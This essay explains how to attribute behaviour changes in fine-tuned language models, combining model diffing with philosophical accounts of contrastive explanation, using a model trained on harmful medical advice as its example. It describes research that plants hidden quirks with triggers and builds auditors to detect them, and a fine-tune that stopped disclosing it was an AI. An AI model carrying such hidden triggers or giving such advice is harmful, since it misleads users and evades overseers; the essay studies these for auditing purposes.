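# Choosing the right foil when explaining what fine-tuning changed in a model

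## Fine-tuned models, reference models and the questions asked about them

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. A developer trains it on a smaller, more specific set of examples and gets a model that behaves differently. A safety team may then ask why the new model flatters its users, or an investigator may ask why it gave a harmful answer, and the usual reply is that fine-tuning caused it. That reply is hard to assess until someone specifies both what the model might have done instead and which other model it is being compared with. The correct explanation may change if either of these changes.

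### What training changes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. The softmax function turns each logit z into a probability by dividing exp(z) by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. In an invented example, a model is given the words "With chest pain like that you should" and computes a logit of 3 for "call" and 1 for "wait". This makes "call" e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "wait". If further training changes the logit for "call" to 1 and the logit for "wait" to 2, "wait" becomes about 2.7 times as likely as "call".

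Between the tokens and the logits lies a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe the standard design, the transformer, as a running sum. At each token position the model holds a vector h, and each layer adds two contributions to it:

h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

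Attention carries information from one token position to another. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer and token, and it changes with every prompt. The weights are the entries of the matrices inside the attention and MLP blocks, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the same prompt produces different activations, which lead to different logits and different text.

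Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training, and it starts from random weights. A training program feeds the model general text and adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. The resulting pretrained model, often called a base model, continues text fluently but does not consistently answer questions. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during pretraining.

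The two main kinds of fine-tuning are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are prompts paired with answers, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token, as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The scores might come from a learned estimate of what human raters prefer, or from running code the model wrote. The two methods leave different things to explain, because a supervised model may have learned a behaviour directly from its examples, whereas under reinforcement learning the behaviour had to appear in the model's own attempts before any score could strengthen it.

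Either kind can update all the weights, or only a small addition to them. The commonest way of doing the latter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix W as it was and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose a matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows (sizes invented for illustration). The full matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 131,000. Removing BA also restores the earlier model exactly, which makes LoRA convenient for comparing models.

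A chat assistant has usually gone through several rounds of fine-tuning, so even "the model before fine-tuning" can refer to more than one model. It may be the pretrained model, or an assistant that already follows instructions but has not had the last round.

### One patient, three comparisons

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several small instruction-following models with LoRA on a narrow set of harmful medical advice. In one training example, a person describes lightheadedness, shortness of breath and chest pressure spreading to the jaw. The answer recommends relaxing, waiting a few more days, and contacting a professional only if the symptoms persist.

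Models have been trained on this kind of data, but the following exchange is invented. A patient writes to such a model that his chest hurts and asks what to do, and the model tells him to wait. Why does it tell him to wait?

Philosophers who study explanation have long noticed that such questions tend to imply a "rather than". They write the full form as "why P rather than Q?", where P, the fact, is what happened and Q, the foil, is what did not. Peter Lipton's influential view is that a good answer has to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Even this rough version of his view is enough to distinguish three questions about the patient.

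*Why does this model tell him to wait, when the same model before fine-tuning told him to call an ambulance?* The two models share their architecture, their pretraining and every earlier round of fine-tuning. They differ only in the last round, including everything that came with it: the medical subject matter, the style and length of the answers, the number of training steps, and the fact that the advice was bad. Comparing them shows that the last round caused the change, but not that the bad advice in particular did. Perhaps any additional training on short, confident answers would have made the model less inclined to send people to hospital.

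*Why does it tell him to wait, when a model trained in the same way on good advice tells him to call an ambulance?* Both models were trained on medical questions in the same format and with the same LoRA settings, so only the quality of the advice can account for the difference. Ciaperoni and colleagues trained a comparison model like this and call it a placebo, after the dummy pill in a drug trial. The more general name is a control fine-tune.

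*Why does it tell him to wait, when another model given the same data still tells him to call an ambulance?* Both models trained on the bad advice, so it can't explain the difference between them. The explanation must be something that already differed before this training, such as their size, their pretraining text, or an earlier round of safety training that held up better in one than in the other. A developer choosing which model to build on would want this answer, and pointing to the harmful dataset again wouldn't help them choose.

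The three answers can all be true. But "because it trained on bad advice" does not answer the third question, even though it is true of the model.

### The four slots of a full question

Written out in full, each of those questions has four slots:

- the fine-tuned model, whose behaviour needs explaining;
- its behaviour, here telling the patient to wait;
- the reference model, with which the comparison is made;
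- the foil behaviour, here telling him to call an ambulance.

So far only the reference model has varied, but the foil behaviour matters as much. With the model before fine-tuning as the reference, we can ask why the new model says "wait" rather than "call an ambulance". A plausible answer is that some training examples played down urgent symptoms. If we instead ask why it says "wait" rather than declining to give medical advice at all, the patient, the prompt and the model's reply are the same, but those examples no longer stand out as the explanation. Training on any set of direct answers to medical questions, including good ones, might have made the model less likely to decline.

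The reference model also has to show the foil behaviour, or at least show it more often than the fine-tuned model does. If the original model already told patients with chest pain to wait, the question "why does it now say this, when the earlier model said to call?" is about a change that never happened.

"More often" brings in the question of what a behaviour is. It can be a single output to a single prompt, or it can be a disposition that shows up over many prompts, and the two call for different evidence. Ciaperoni and colleagues allow for both. They attach a metric B to the behaviour, which takes the value 1 or 0 on one prompt and becomes a percentage over a set of prompts. A behavioural shift has occurred when B changes by more than a threshold chosen beforehand. Their own invented illustration follows a model through two changes, with a threshold of 10 percentage points. The original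 version recommends urgent care in 85% of the cases that need it. A medical fine-tune raises this to 90%, which is below the threshold and so counts as no shift. A new prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning then brings it down to 20%, a clear shift. (They call each of the three versions a checkpoint, a wider use of the word than the usual one, since a new prompt changes no weights.)

The definition uses the version just before as its reference model. If the last version is compared with the original instead, the drop is 65 points rather than 70, which hardly matters. But the two models being compared now differ by two interventions, the fine-tune and the prompt, and the drop alone doesn't show which of them caused it.

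The ordinary claim "fine-tuning made the model tell patients to wait" specifies the fine-tuned model and the behaviour, but not the reference model or the foil behaviour. Readers will fill in both without noticing, and may not choose the ones the writer had in mind. Suppose a researcher has compared the new model only with the original. A reader who cares about data quality may well take the claim to be about the bad advice, which the researcher would have needed the control fine-tune to support. A reader at another company may take it as a warning that the same data would have the same effect on their model, for which nobody has any evidence yet.

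Most tools for explaining neural networks show why a model produces a given output. Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that this is not enough to determine what fine-tuning changed. A tool may correctly identify an internal feature that drives the reply "wait", but it cannot show whether fine-tuning put the feature there or the model had it all along. This seems right, and even a perfect tool would have this limit if applied only to the fine-tuned model, because the missing information is about the model before fine-tuning.

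### Where "model diffing" came from

"Model diffing" is the study of how two related models differ. The name comes from software, where a "diff" lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) write in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that, as far as they know, OpenAI's Clarity team first posed the problem in 2018. The team worked on neural network interpretability and included Chris Olah. The researcher Evan Hubinger gave an early public description the next year in a forum post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), which describes a systematic way of comparing models at the level of high-level concepts and abstractions. He suggested that an overseer could use it to follow how a model changes during training. Lindsey and colleagues instead emphasize safety reviews, where a reviewer could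 concentrate on what had changed since the last deployed version.

Explaining only what fine-tuning changed is appealing because explaining the whole model could be a huge task. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* reports that Olah thought a whole network could in principle be translated into code that people can understand, but warned that the code might be as large as the entire Linux kernel. Despite progress since then, explaining a whole model still looks difficult. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for tracing a model's computation explain the production of one specific token, and that an analysis can find a real causal pathway while missing others that contribute to the same behaviour. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the problem to reviewing a software update, where programmers use a diff tool to find the 50 lines that changed instead of auditing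 a million.

The analogy works only if fine-tuning changes little, and there are some grounds for thinking it does. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pretraining, and Lindsey and colleagues cite findings that fine-tuned models keep using much the same internal mechanisms as the models they came from. This gives them "hope" that there is a small set of changes against a mostly unchanged background, but the evidence does not guarantee this. A small change in the weights can still be hard to find in behaviour. *Diff Mining* (2026) points out that a fine-tuned model may misbehave only in rare contexts that nobody thought to test.

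Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* provides some direct evidence that comparison helps. The team built an auditor, a language model that prompts other models and reports what it finds in their replies. They planted subtle quirks by rewriting a model's answers under certain conditions, such as by making them about 10% longer or switching the indentation in Python code between two spaces and four. An auditor that could question both the altered and the unaltered model almost always scored higher than one that could question only the altered model. In one case, the indentation changed whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The auditor with both models reported the two indentation styles but missed the trigger. The other auditor, which had no second model to help it tell planted quirks from old ones, reported that the model's short stories kept naming cats and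 dogs "Barnaby".

The same team also tested a model that had actually been fine-tuned, a version of Google's Gemma-2-9b trained to assume that its user is a woman. Their auditor compared it with the original and found several differences that the team confirmed in spot checks. The fine-tuned model wrote shorter answers with less formatting, and in safety-critical conversations it no longer introduced itself as an AI before offering help. The auditor did not report the assumption about the user's gender. It had correctly described how the model differed from the original, but the researchers had hoped to learn what the model was trained to do.

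## How a foil selects the explanation

Google DeepMind's auditor found real differences between two models but missed the one its designers hoped it would find. Philosophers have met a similar difficulty with causes, because any event has far more of them than people want to know about. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which he stresses is large. The causes of a car crash include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother. People who name different items as "the cause" may agree completely about what happened and disagree only about which part matters for their purposes.

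A model's reply also has a causal history. When the fine-tuned model tells the patient with chest pain to wait, the causes include its pretraining text, its architecture, every round of fine-tuning and the words he typed. Accounts of contrastive explanation rely in large part on the foil to select the few causes that explain the reply.

Lipton illustrates this in *Making a Difference* with a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, while a member of the World Health Organization blames the government's failure to stock enough food. Both have named a real cause. The drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, when there was no drought. But it doesn't explain why India has a famine rather than another country that also had a drought. The government's failure to stock enough food is a better explanation of that contrast.

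### Topic, contrast class and relevance

An explanation, for van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, is an answer to a why-question, and three components determine which question someone is asking:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the proposition the questioner wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set that contains the topic and its alternatives. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing can count as a reason. The wording of a question seldom reveals X or R, so the context has to supply them. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may contrast the apple with a pear, or eating it with refusing it. Gijsbers (2017), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, retells Alan Garfinkel's example of a priest who asks the bank robber Willy Sutton why he robs banks. Sutton replies, "Because that is where the money is." His answer explains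 why he robs banks rather than other establishments, but the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than leading a decent life.

The relevance relation can vary even when the contrast class stays the same, so specifying the foil doesn't settle which kind of explanation someone wants. Someone who asks why an electrical conductor warped rather than keeping its shape may want the events that led up to it, such as moisture condensing in a switch. If those are already known, the same person may want a standing condition, such as a strong magnetic field. Likewise, if two people ask why the model said "wait" rather than "call an ambulance", one may want a fact about the training examples and the other a fact about the model's activations.

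A why-question also presupposes that its topic is true and every other member of its contrast class is false. If what we already accept does not imply this, then in van Fraassen's terms the question does not arise. For example, the question "Why does the fine-tuned model, rather than the original, tell the patient to wait?" does not arise when both models tell him to wait.

Where the question does arise, a good answer has to favour the topic over its alternatives, even if it makes the topic itself less probable. Suppose a model says "wait" on 30% of runs and "call" on 60% (all numbers here are invented). Further training then teaches it to decline most medical questions, and it now says "wait" on 25% of runs and "call" on 5%. "Wait" was half as likely as "call" and is now five times as likely. The extra training therefore favours "wait" over "call", but it would be a bad answer to why the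 model says "wait" rather than declining.

Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that this theory puts no limits on R. Lloyd and Anderson (1993) report Kitcher and Salmon's main example in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*. The topic is that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the contrast class contains his dying on each other date that year, and R is astral influence. Under the theory, a true description of the positions of the stars and planets counts as a relevant answer. Kitcher and Salmon concluded that on such a theory "almost anything can explain almost anything".

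Lloyd and Anderson think this misreads van Fraassen. On their reading, accepted science determines which factors are relevant at all, and the questioner's interests then select among those. Accepted science rules out astrological factors, so van Fraassen would reject the Kennedy question, just as Kitcher and Salmon do. Kitcher and Salmon had anticipated a constraint like this and argued that it would force van Fraassen to give up his empiricism, because he would have to grant theories an objective virtue beyond fitting the observations. Lloyd and Anderson answer that realists and empiricists alike can tell which relations are objective only by relying on the theories they accept.

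The reply deals with astrology well enough, but it helps less where a science has no settled list of relevant factors, and research on the insides of neural networks doesn't have one yet. Lewis and Lipton avoid the problem by requiring in advance that whatever explains the contrast be a cause.

### Three rules for choosing the cause

Some facts and foils are incompatible, as when one runner rather than another wins a race. Others are compatible, as in the standard example of why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, since both men could have had it. Paresis develops in a minority of people with late-stage syphilis and in nobody else.

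The simplest rule, which Lipton calls the exclusion model, is to explain the fact and then point out that it ruled out the foil. This can't work for compatible contrasts, since Smith's paresis didn't prevent Jones from getting it. It also fails for incompatible ones. Suppose Johnson won a race at high altitude, where he and Williams both run especially well and Christie does not. The altitude helps explain why Johnson rather than Christie won, but not why Johnson rather than Williams did. The exclusion model implies that it explains both or neither, because Johnson's victory ruled out a win by either rival.

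Lewis proposed a rule that we can use to distinguish Christie from Williams. An explanation of why P rather than Q happened should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. He gave the example of why he visited Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford. Monash had invited him, and that invitation would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. His wish to be among good friends was also a cause of his going to Monash, but it would have been a cause of his going to Oxford too, since he had good friends there as well. Under the rule, the invitation therefore explains why he went to Monash rather than Oxford and the wish does not, which is the correct result.

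Lipton objects that the rule accepts too many explanations. If Smith and Jones both had syphilis, Smith's syphilis cannot explain why he rather than Jones got paresis. The rule still accepts it, because Smith's syphilis was a cause of his own paresis and would not have been a cause of Jones's. One man's infection does not give another man paresis. The rule also accepts India's lack of food reserves as an explanation of why India rather than Egypt had a famine, even if Egypt had no reserves either. The same problem arises when the fact and the foil are incompatible. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would no longer explain his choice of Monash over Oxford, but the rule would still accept it.

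Revising the rule to refer to types of cause gives the right result when there are two invitations, but it also rejects the good explanation in the original case. The revised rule requires a cause of P of a type that would not have caused Q. With two invitations, it correctly rejects the Monash invitation as an explanation, since an invitation would also have been a cause of his going to Oxford. But assuming he only goes where he is invited, an invitation would have been among the causes of his going to Oxford even if, in fact, only Monash invited him.

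Lipton's own rule, the difference condition, is that explaining why P rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the case where Q failed to occur. The rule resembles John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", the reasoning behind controlled experiments. Mill compares two cases that differ in only one plausible cause. If the effect occurs only in the case where that factor is present, he infers that the factor is a cause. Lipton uses the same comparison to explain an effect by a cause, rather than to infer the cause from the effect.

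The table applies the rules to four of these cases. Only the difference condition gives the right verdict in every row.

| Proposed cause | Does it explain the contrast? | Exclusion model | Lewis's rule | Difference condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's syphilis, when Jones had none | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smith's syphilis, when Jones had it too | No | No | Yes | No |
| Monash's invitation, when Oxford sent none | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
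| Monash's invitation, when Oxford sent one too | No | Yes | Yes | No |

### The rules applied to the patient

A question about two models has the same form as the question about Smith and Jones. The fact is that the fine-tuned model output "wait", and the event that did not happen is the reference model outputting "wait". The reference model instead showed the foil behaviour, which was telling the patient to call an ambulance.

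The exclusion model doesn't work for any such question. The two language models run separately, so one model's reply doesn't prevent the other from giving the same reply. Within a single reply, "wait" rules out "call", but it equally rules out declining to give advice. Under the exclusion model, one explanation would therefore be enough for both contrasts, although training examples that play down urgent symptoms explain only why the model didn't say "call".

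Lewis's rule fails in ordinary comparisons between models because it accepts factors that both models share. For example, we might compare this model with another that trained on the same bad advice but still tells the patient to call. This model's training run was a cause of its saying "wait", but would not have been a cause of the other model's saying "wait", because that model had its own training run on its own weights. The rule therefore accepts "because it trained on bad advice" even though both models did, as in the case of the two men who both had syphilis. The same problem arises with a control fine-tune. The number of training steps, the question format and the LoRA settings all belong to this model's own run, so the rule accepts any of them that helped cause the reply, even though the control's were identical.

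The difference condition rules out whatever the two models share, which gives the same three answers that section one reached without a rule. If the foil is the model before fine-tuning, everything in the last round of training remains as a possible explanation. If the foil is the control fine-tune, only the quality of the advice remains. If the foil is the other model given the same data, only what already differed before that training remains. The condition also requires the difference to be a cause of the reply. Two fine-tuned models may differ in many ways that do not affect either model's reply about chest pain, and listing those differences does not explain the reply.

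### The reference model as a stand-in

To explain why facts about Jones help us understand what happened to Smith, Lipton begins with how experiments work. A researcher who compares a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't would prefer to compare the first case with itself. In this example, that means comparing Smith as he is with Smith as he would have been without paresis. Nobody can observe that second Smith, so the researcher finds or constructs a double as similar to him as possible and observes the double instead.

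Lipton thinks contrastive questions often work in the same way. When we ask why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, we often want to know what would have been different about Smith if he had not had it. Jones stands in for Smith without paresis. This would also explain why "rather than" suggests incompatible alternatives even when both men could have fallen ill, since the underlying contrast is between Smith's having paresis and his not having it.

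We can get a much closer comparison case for a model than for a person. Nobody can rerun Smith's life without syphilis, but a developer who has kept a checkpoint can train from it again on good advice. The control fine-tune is still a second model with its own history, so we can use it to infer what the first model would have been like only to the extent that nothing else differed between the two runs.

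The question "why did Smith get paresis rather than not get it?" is about Smith alone and leaves Jones out, but to answer it, we would have to say what would have been different earlier if Smith had not got paresis. Counterfactuals that run backwards in time like this are vague. If Johnson had not won a race, for example, he might have slept badly beforehand, or a faster runner might have entered. Ordinary counterfactuals run forwards, and many are plainly true, such as that Johnson would not have won if he had never trained.

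Lewis's strict answer was that the past would have stayed as it was until a small "miracle", a breach of the actual laws of nature, changed the outcome. Lipton objects that this makes the laws of nature absurdly fragile. He also points out that Lewis's own rule needs the past to vary. If Lewis had gone to Oxford out of a wish to see friends, he would have written different letters and booked different tickets. If everything had instead gone exactly as it did until the last moment, nothing would show that the wish, rather than the Monash invitation, would have been a cause of his going to Oxford.

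Lipton instead lets the past vary and uses the foil to determine how much. The foil does this in two ways, which he calls focusing and fixing.

*Focusing* narrows down what we imagine happening instead. Johnson could have lost in countless ways, but "lost to Christie" is much more definite. Garfinkel called this a "limited negation". A model can also fail to say "wait" in countless ways. It can tell the patient to call, decline to answer, ask him a question or reply in Portuguese, and naming the foil behaviour specifies which one is meant. But Khalifa, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, requires a foil to be something one could reasonably have expected in the same circumstances, which rules out questions such as why two and two make four rather than London being in Asia.

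*Fixing* holds constant the part of the past that the two cases share. If India had not had a famine, that could have been because the rains came or because the granaries were full. Comparing this year with other years, when there were no reserves either, holds the lack of reserves constant and lets the drought vary. Comparing India with other countries that had a drought holds the drought constant and lets the reserves vary. For a fine-tuned model, the choice of reference model determines what is held constant.

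Fixing holds constant even the similarities nobody knows about. No one has read all of a large model's pretraining text, but a control fine-tuned from the same checkpoint shares every word of it. A strange medical forum somewhere in that text therefore cannot be what separates the two models, though it may be part of why bad advice had the effect it did.

### Why the histories should be mostly shared

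A good reference model should therefore share most of its history with the fine-tuned model. Suppose that ten causes contributed to the reply "wait". If the reference model's history contains counterparts for nine of them, the difference condition eliminates those nine, and the question has a definite answer. If it contains counterparts for only two, eight candidates remain, and the condition doesn't rank them. (The numbers are invented, and real causes can't be counted this simply, because Lewis warns that there is no one right way of carving up a causal history.) The behaviour of a reference model with a very different history is also weak evidence of what the fine-tuned model would have done under other training.

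Lipton gives a practical reason for wanting few candidates. He imagines that his car is belching black smoke and a god gives him a complete scientific explanation, including every law and condition. The explanation may be little use to him, because many causes of the smoke also make the car run, and removing one of those would only stop the engine. He is more likely to find the part to repair if he asks why the car smokes instead of running as it should. A team whose model tells heart patients to wait has the same problem, because much of what produces that reply also produces the model's grammar and medical knowledge.

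Comparing two models leaves out any cause they share, however important it is. Oxygen is as much a cause of a fire as the spark, but we leave it out of the explanation because it is normally there whether or not anything burns. If the bad advice affected the model only because of a weakness in its earlier safety training, a comparison with a control fine-tuned from the same checkpoint will never reveal that weakness, but a comparison with a model whose safety training was different might.

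### Which absence counts, and what if there are several differences?

The difference condition requires the absence of a "corresponding" event, and Lipton admits he has no principled account of correspondence. Cambridge didn't invite Lewis to visit, but that absence and the Monash invitation together don't explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. We can usually tell which absence is relevant without being able to say how.

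An absence can also be the explanation. In *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012) discuss milk that went sour because Clover didn't put it back in the fridge. The Queen didn't put it back either, and the milk would have stayed fresh if she had, so they ask why only Clover's omission explains the souring. Lewis was willing to count all such absences as causes and say that most aren't worth mentioning. Lavelle and colleagues think this counts far too many absences as causes.

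They begin by amending Lipton's difference condition, which as he states it seems to accept only events present in the history of the fact. Their version also allows an event that is missing from the history of the fact but present in the history of the foil. Suppose twin brothers go to sea, and Roger gets scurvy but Giles doesn't, because Giles has been eating fresh fruit and vegetables and Roger hasn't. The amendment looks less odd given that any contrast can be reversed. If we asked instead why Giles stayed healthy when Roger fell ill, we would cite the same difference as something present.

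On this view, an absence explains a contrast only if the missing thing is, or would have been, present in the foil's history. When Daisy's houseplant dies because she didn't water it, the assumed foil is a living plant that Daisy looks after, so other people's failure to water it doesn't explain the death. Fine-tuning data needs the same test, because any dataset lacks almost everything. The bad medical advice contained no examples that sent a patient with chest pain to hospital, no cardiology lectures and no Portuguese. If the control fine-tune's data included such hospital examples but also lacked the lectures and the Portuguese, then of these three absences only the missing hospital examples could explain how the models differ.

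Lavelle and colleagues check a candidate explanation with a test called difference closure, which changes the fact's history to match the foil's only in the respect being tested, then checks whether the foil outcome follows. Daisy's housekeeper, accused of killing the plant by not watering it, can reply that it had a fatal mould and would have died anyway. It is too late to test this on the plant, but a model developer can add the missing examples, train again from the same checkpoint and ask the new model about chest pain. If the answer is still "wait", the absence of those examples was not the explanation.

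The solution depends on having a definite history for the foil. If the foil is hypothetical, someone has to construct its history and decide where it branches off from the actual one. Clover says that she always puts the milk back, and forgot this time only because of a phone call about a job interview. Lavelle and colleagues accept both her omission and the call as explanations of why the milk went sour, and suggest that the call may be the better one. A reference model that someone has actually trained leaves less room for such choices, because its history is on record. Even so, it takes care to establish that something is absent, and tools that sort a model's internal features into "present" and "absent" can misclassify them.

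Lipton says that fact and foil seldom if ever differ in a single cause, and he leaves open what an explanation requires when several causes work together or against each other. The example of bad advice about chest pressure ended by telling the person to contact a professional if the symptoms persisted. Suppose that most of the bad examples ended like that and the good ones did not. The bad advice would then make the model more likely to say "wait", and the closing sentence would make it a little more likely to say "call". We can use the difference condition to identify the bad advice as a cause with no counterpart in the control, but not to measure how strongly the advice acted or how much the closing sentence counteracted it. Separating the two effects takes more comparisons, for instance with a control that has the closing sentence but not the bad advice.

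### One history, two possible outcomes

In the examples so far, the fact and the foil have had separate histories. Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, argues that the difference condition fails when they share one. If a coin heavily biased towards heads lands heads, the bias explains why it landed heads rather than tails. But there was only one toss, so the bias is not an event that happened in one case and not in another. Lipton had noticed a similar gap. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, even though there is no second thermometer to compare it with.

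Sober's replacement covers both patterns. A causal account X explains why E rather than A if X, E and not-A are all true, X adequately describes what caused E and what caused not-A, and E is more probable than A according to X. The last requirement matters for language models because they usually choose each token partly at random. In section one's invented example, further training made "wait" about 2.7 times as likely as "call" to come next, or 73% against 27% if we consider only those two. When the model says "wait", those probabilities can explain why it said "wait" rather than "call". When it says "call", they can't explain why it said "call" rather than "wait", and if the choice was truly random, it seems nothing else can.

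This is a reason to be careful about explaining a single sampled reply. The difference condition applies well when two models differ in how often they output "wait" across a hundred runs, because each model has its own training history. But a contrast between two replies that one model might have given on one run is like the coin toss, because both replies share the same training history.

### Two explanations in one question

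Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, goes further and denies that the Smith-and-Jones question contains an ordinary foil. He rewrites it as two questions: why did Smith get paresis rather than not get it, and why did Jones not get paresis rather than get it? He calls this a "contrast of parallels". The two cases have the same possible outcomes but different actual ones, and one generalization explains both. Here the generalization is that people with untreated syphilis, and no others, get paresis (he sets aside for the moment that few of them do). We apply it once to Smith and once to Jones. Asking why Jones rather than Smith won an essay prize is different, because we need to apply the rule that the best essay wins only once to answer it.

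The four slots of a full question about fine-tuning fit this analysis closely. "Why does the fine-tuned model say 'wait' when the control says 'call'?" becomes two questions: why does the fine-tuned model say "wait" rather than "call", and why does the control say "call" rather than "wait"? The reference model's behaviour therefore needs explaining too, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the control says "call" only because its training data happened to include this patient's message almost word for word. A generalization about careless advice would then not explain the control's reply, and the comparison would show much less about careless advice than it seemed to.

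Gijsbers and Lipton therefore disagree about Jones's role in the explanation. Lipton often treats him as a device for asking about Smith, while Gijsbers thinks the explanation is equally about both men. Neither view seems right for every question about models. An investigator who wants to know why one model gave one patient a dangerous answer cares about that model and uses the control fine-tune only as a stand-in. A developer choosing between two pretrained models wants to understand both.

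### Questions with no foil

In 2011 Gijsbers held that every why-question must have a foil, since "why P?" can always become "why P rather than not P?". In a later paper, he accepts that someone can sensibly ask why there is a green flame here while denying that they have any contrast in mind, whether with a red flame, a green leaf or no flame. But someone who refuses every particular contrast is asking about every way in which there might have failed to be a green flame here. A full answer would have to include everything that made a difference to there being one, which nobody can provide.

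On this view, a contrastive explanation is part of the full explanation, so it can be easier to give. Lipton once went to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all. Someone answering the contrastive question can take for granted that he went to one of the two. Similarly, someone explaining why the model said "wait" rather than "call" can take for granted that it advised the patient. Some philosophers say all explanation is contrastive, and others say contrasts reduce to something more basic. Gijsbers concludes that they are arguing about little more than the word "explanation".

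We still need to choose a foil even when we can give a cause that was sufficient for the event. Gijsbers borrows an example that shows why. He looks out of his third-floor window, sees his colleague Peter falling past it and asks why. Someone answers that a second earlier Peter was falling past the fifth floor, adds the laws of motion, and notes that nothing was in the way. This is all true, and it guarantees that Peter would pass the third floor. But it explains why he was there rather than stuck in mid-air between the floors, when the question was why he was there rather than safely inside. A record of the activations in a model's last layer can be just as complete and unhelpful. It determines that "wait" got a higher logit than "call", but a doctor who asks why the model would tell a man with chest pain to wait learns almost nothing from it.

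## Contrastive questions in a causal model

A doctor who asks why a model tells heart patients to wait wants to know what would have had to be different for those patients to get better advice. We can work this out with a structural causal model, a set of equations with one for each variable that depends on others. The equations let us calculate what happens when we change one variable and leave the rest alone.

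Three variables are enough for a simple account of fine-tuning. M is the pretrained model, D is the fine-tuning data and Y is the behaviour that results:

Y = f(M, D, U)

U is everything else that affects the reply, such as the wording of the prompt, the order of the training examples and the random numbers used to sample each token. The intervention D ← control means that we replace the data with control data and recalculate Y with M and U unchanged.

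Suppose the patient's model started from a pretrained model called A, and that the developer could have started from another, called B. In this invented case, U is the same throughout and the equation gives:

- f(A, bad advice) = "wait"
- f(A, control data) = "call"
- f(B, bad advice) = "call"
- f(B, control data) = "call"

### Counterfactual and bi-factual questions

Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, uses equations like these to separate two kinds of question. A counterfactual question, "why P rather than Q?", is about a single case in which P happened and Q did not. A bi-factual question, "why P here but Q there?", is about two cases, and both P and Q actually happened. (In an earlier version, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Miller called them "alternative" and "congruent" questions.)

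Comparing two existing checkpoints is bi-factual, because both have given their replies. One of Miller's examples is an algorithm that gives a different output after being updated with new data. Asking what this model would have said without the bad advice is counterfactual, because it concerns something that didn't happen to this model.

The answer to either kind of question is a pair of values, one that a variable actually had and one that it had, or would have had, in the contrasting case. For a counterfactual question, the pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩ is a contrastive cause if it meets five conditions:

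- X = x is at least part of a cause of P in the actual case.
- Q is false in the actual case.
- The equations allow some hypothetical case in which X = y is at least part of a cause of Q.
- The two halves of the pair have no value in common, which is Miller's version of the difference condition.
- X includes as many variables as it can without breaking the other conditions.

X may be one variable or several. Miller uses Joseph Halpern's technical definition of "cause". Roughly, a cause is a minimal set of facts such that changing them, perhaps while holding some other facts at their actual values, would have removed the effect.

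The definition for bi-factual questions is simpler. The second actual case replaces the hypothetical one, so X = y must be at least part of a cause of Q in that case.

The counterfactual question about the patient is why the model said "wait" rather than "call". The pair ⟨bad advice, control data⟩ meets all five conditions, but so does ⟨A, B⟩, because starting from B would also have produced "call". The foil behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine whether to cite the data or the pretrained model. A bi-factual question does, if the two cases differ in only one of these. The patient's model differs from A fine-tuned on control data only in the fine-tuning data, and from B fine-tuned on bad advice only in the pretrained model.

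For Miller, a contrastive cause is an explanation only if it includes something the questioner was unsure of. An engineer who chose to train the model on bad advice learns nothing from "it trained on bad advice rather than good". But she may not know the equation, in particular that A reacts badly to such data although B doesn't. Miller's most general definition covers this case because it lets an explanation include part of the equations as well as the values.

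The explanation also becomes more useful if we include the training data as a variable, or the activations if the question is about the model's internal workings. Suppose we instead treat each checkpoint as its own equation that turns prompts into replies. Miller's general definition for bi-factual questions allows the equations to differ, so the explanation of a changed reply would be that the equation changed. That is true whenever two checkpoints reply differently to the same prompt under the same conditions, and it doesn't help anyone prevent the change.

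### When one answer serves for both

Miller illustrates both definitions with an invented program that classifies insects and spiders. In his example, bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. If someone asks why the program classified an image as a bee rather than a fly, the answer is that the image showed a stinger rather than none, and four wings rather than two. The answer is the same if someone asks why the program classified one image as a bee but another as a fly.

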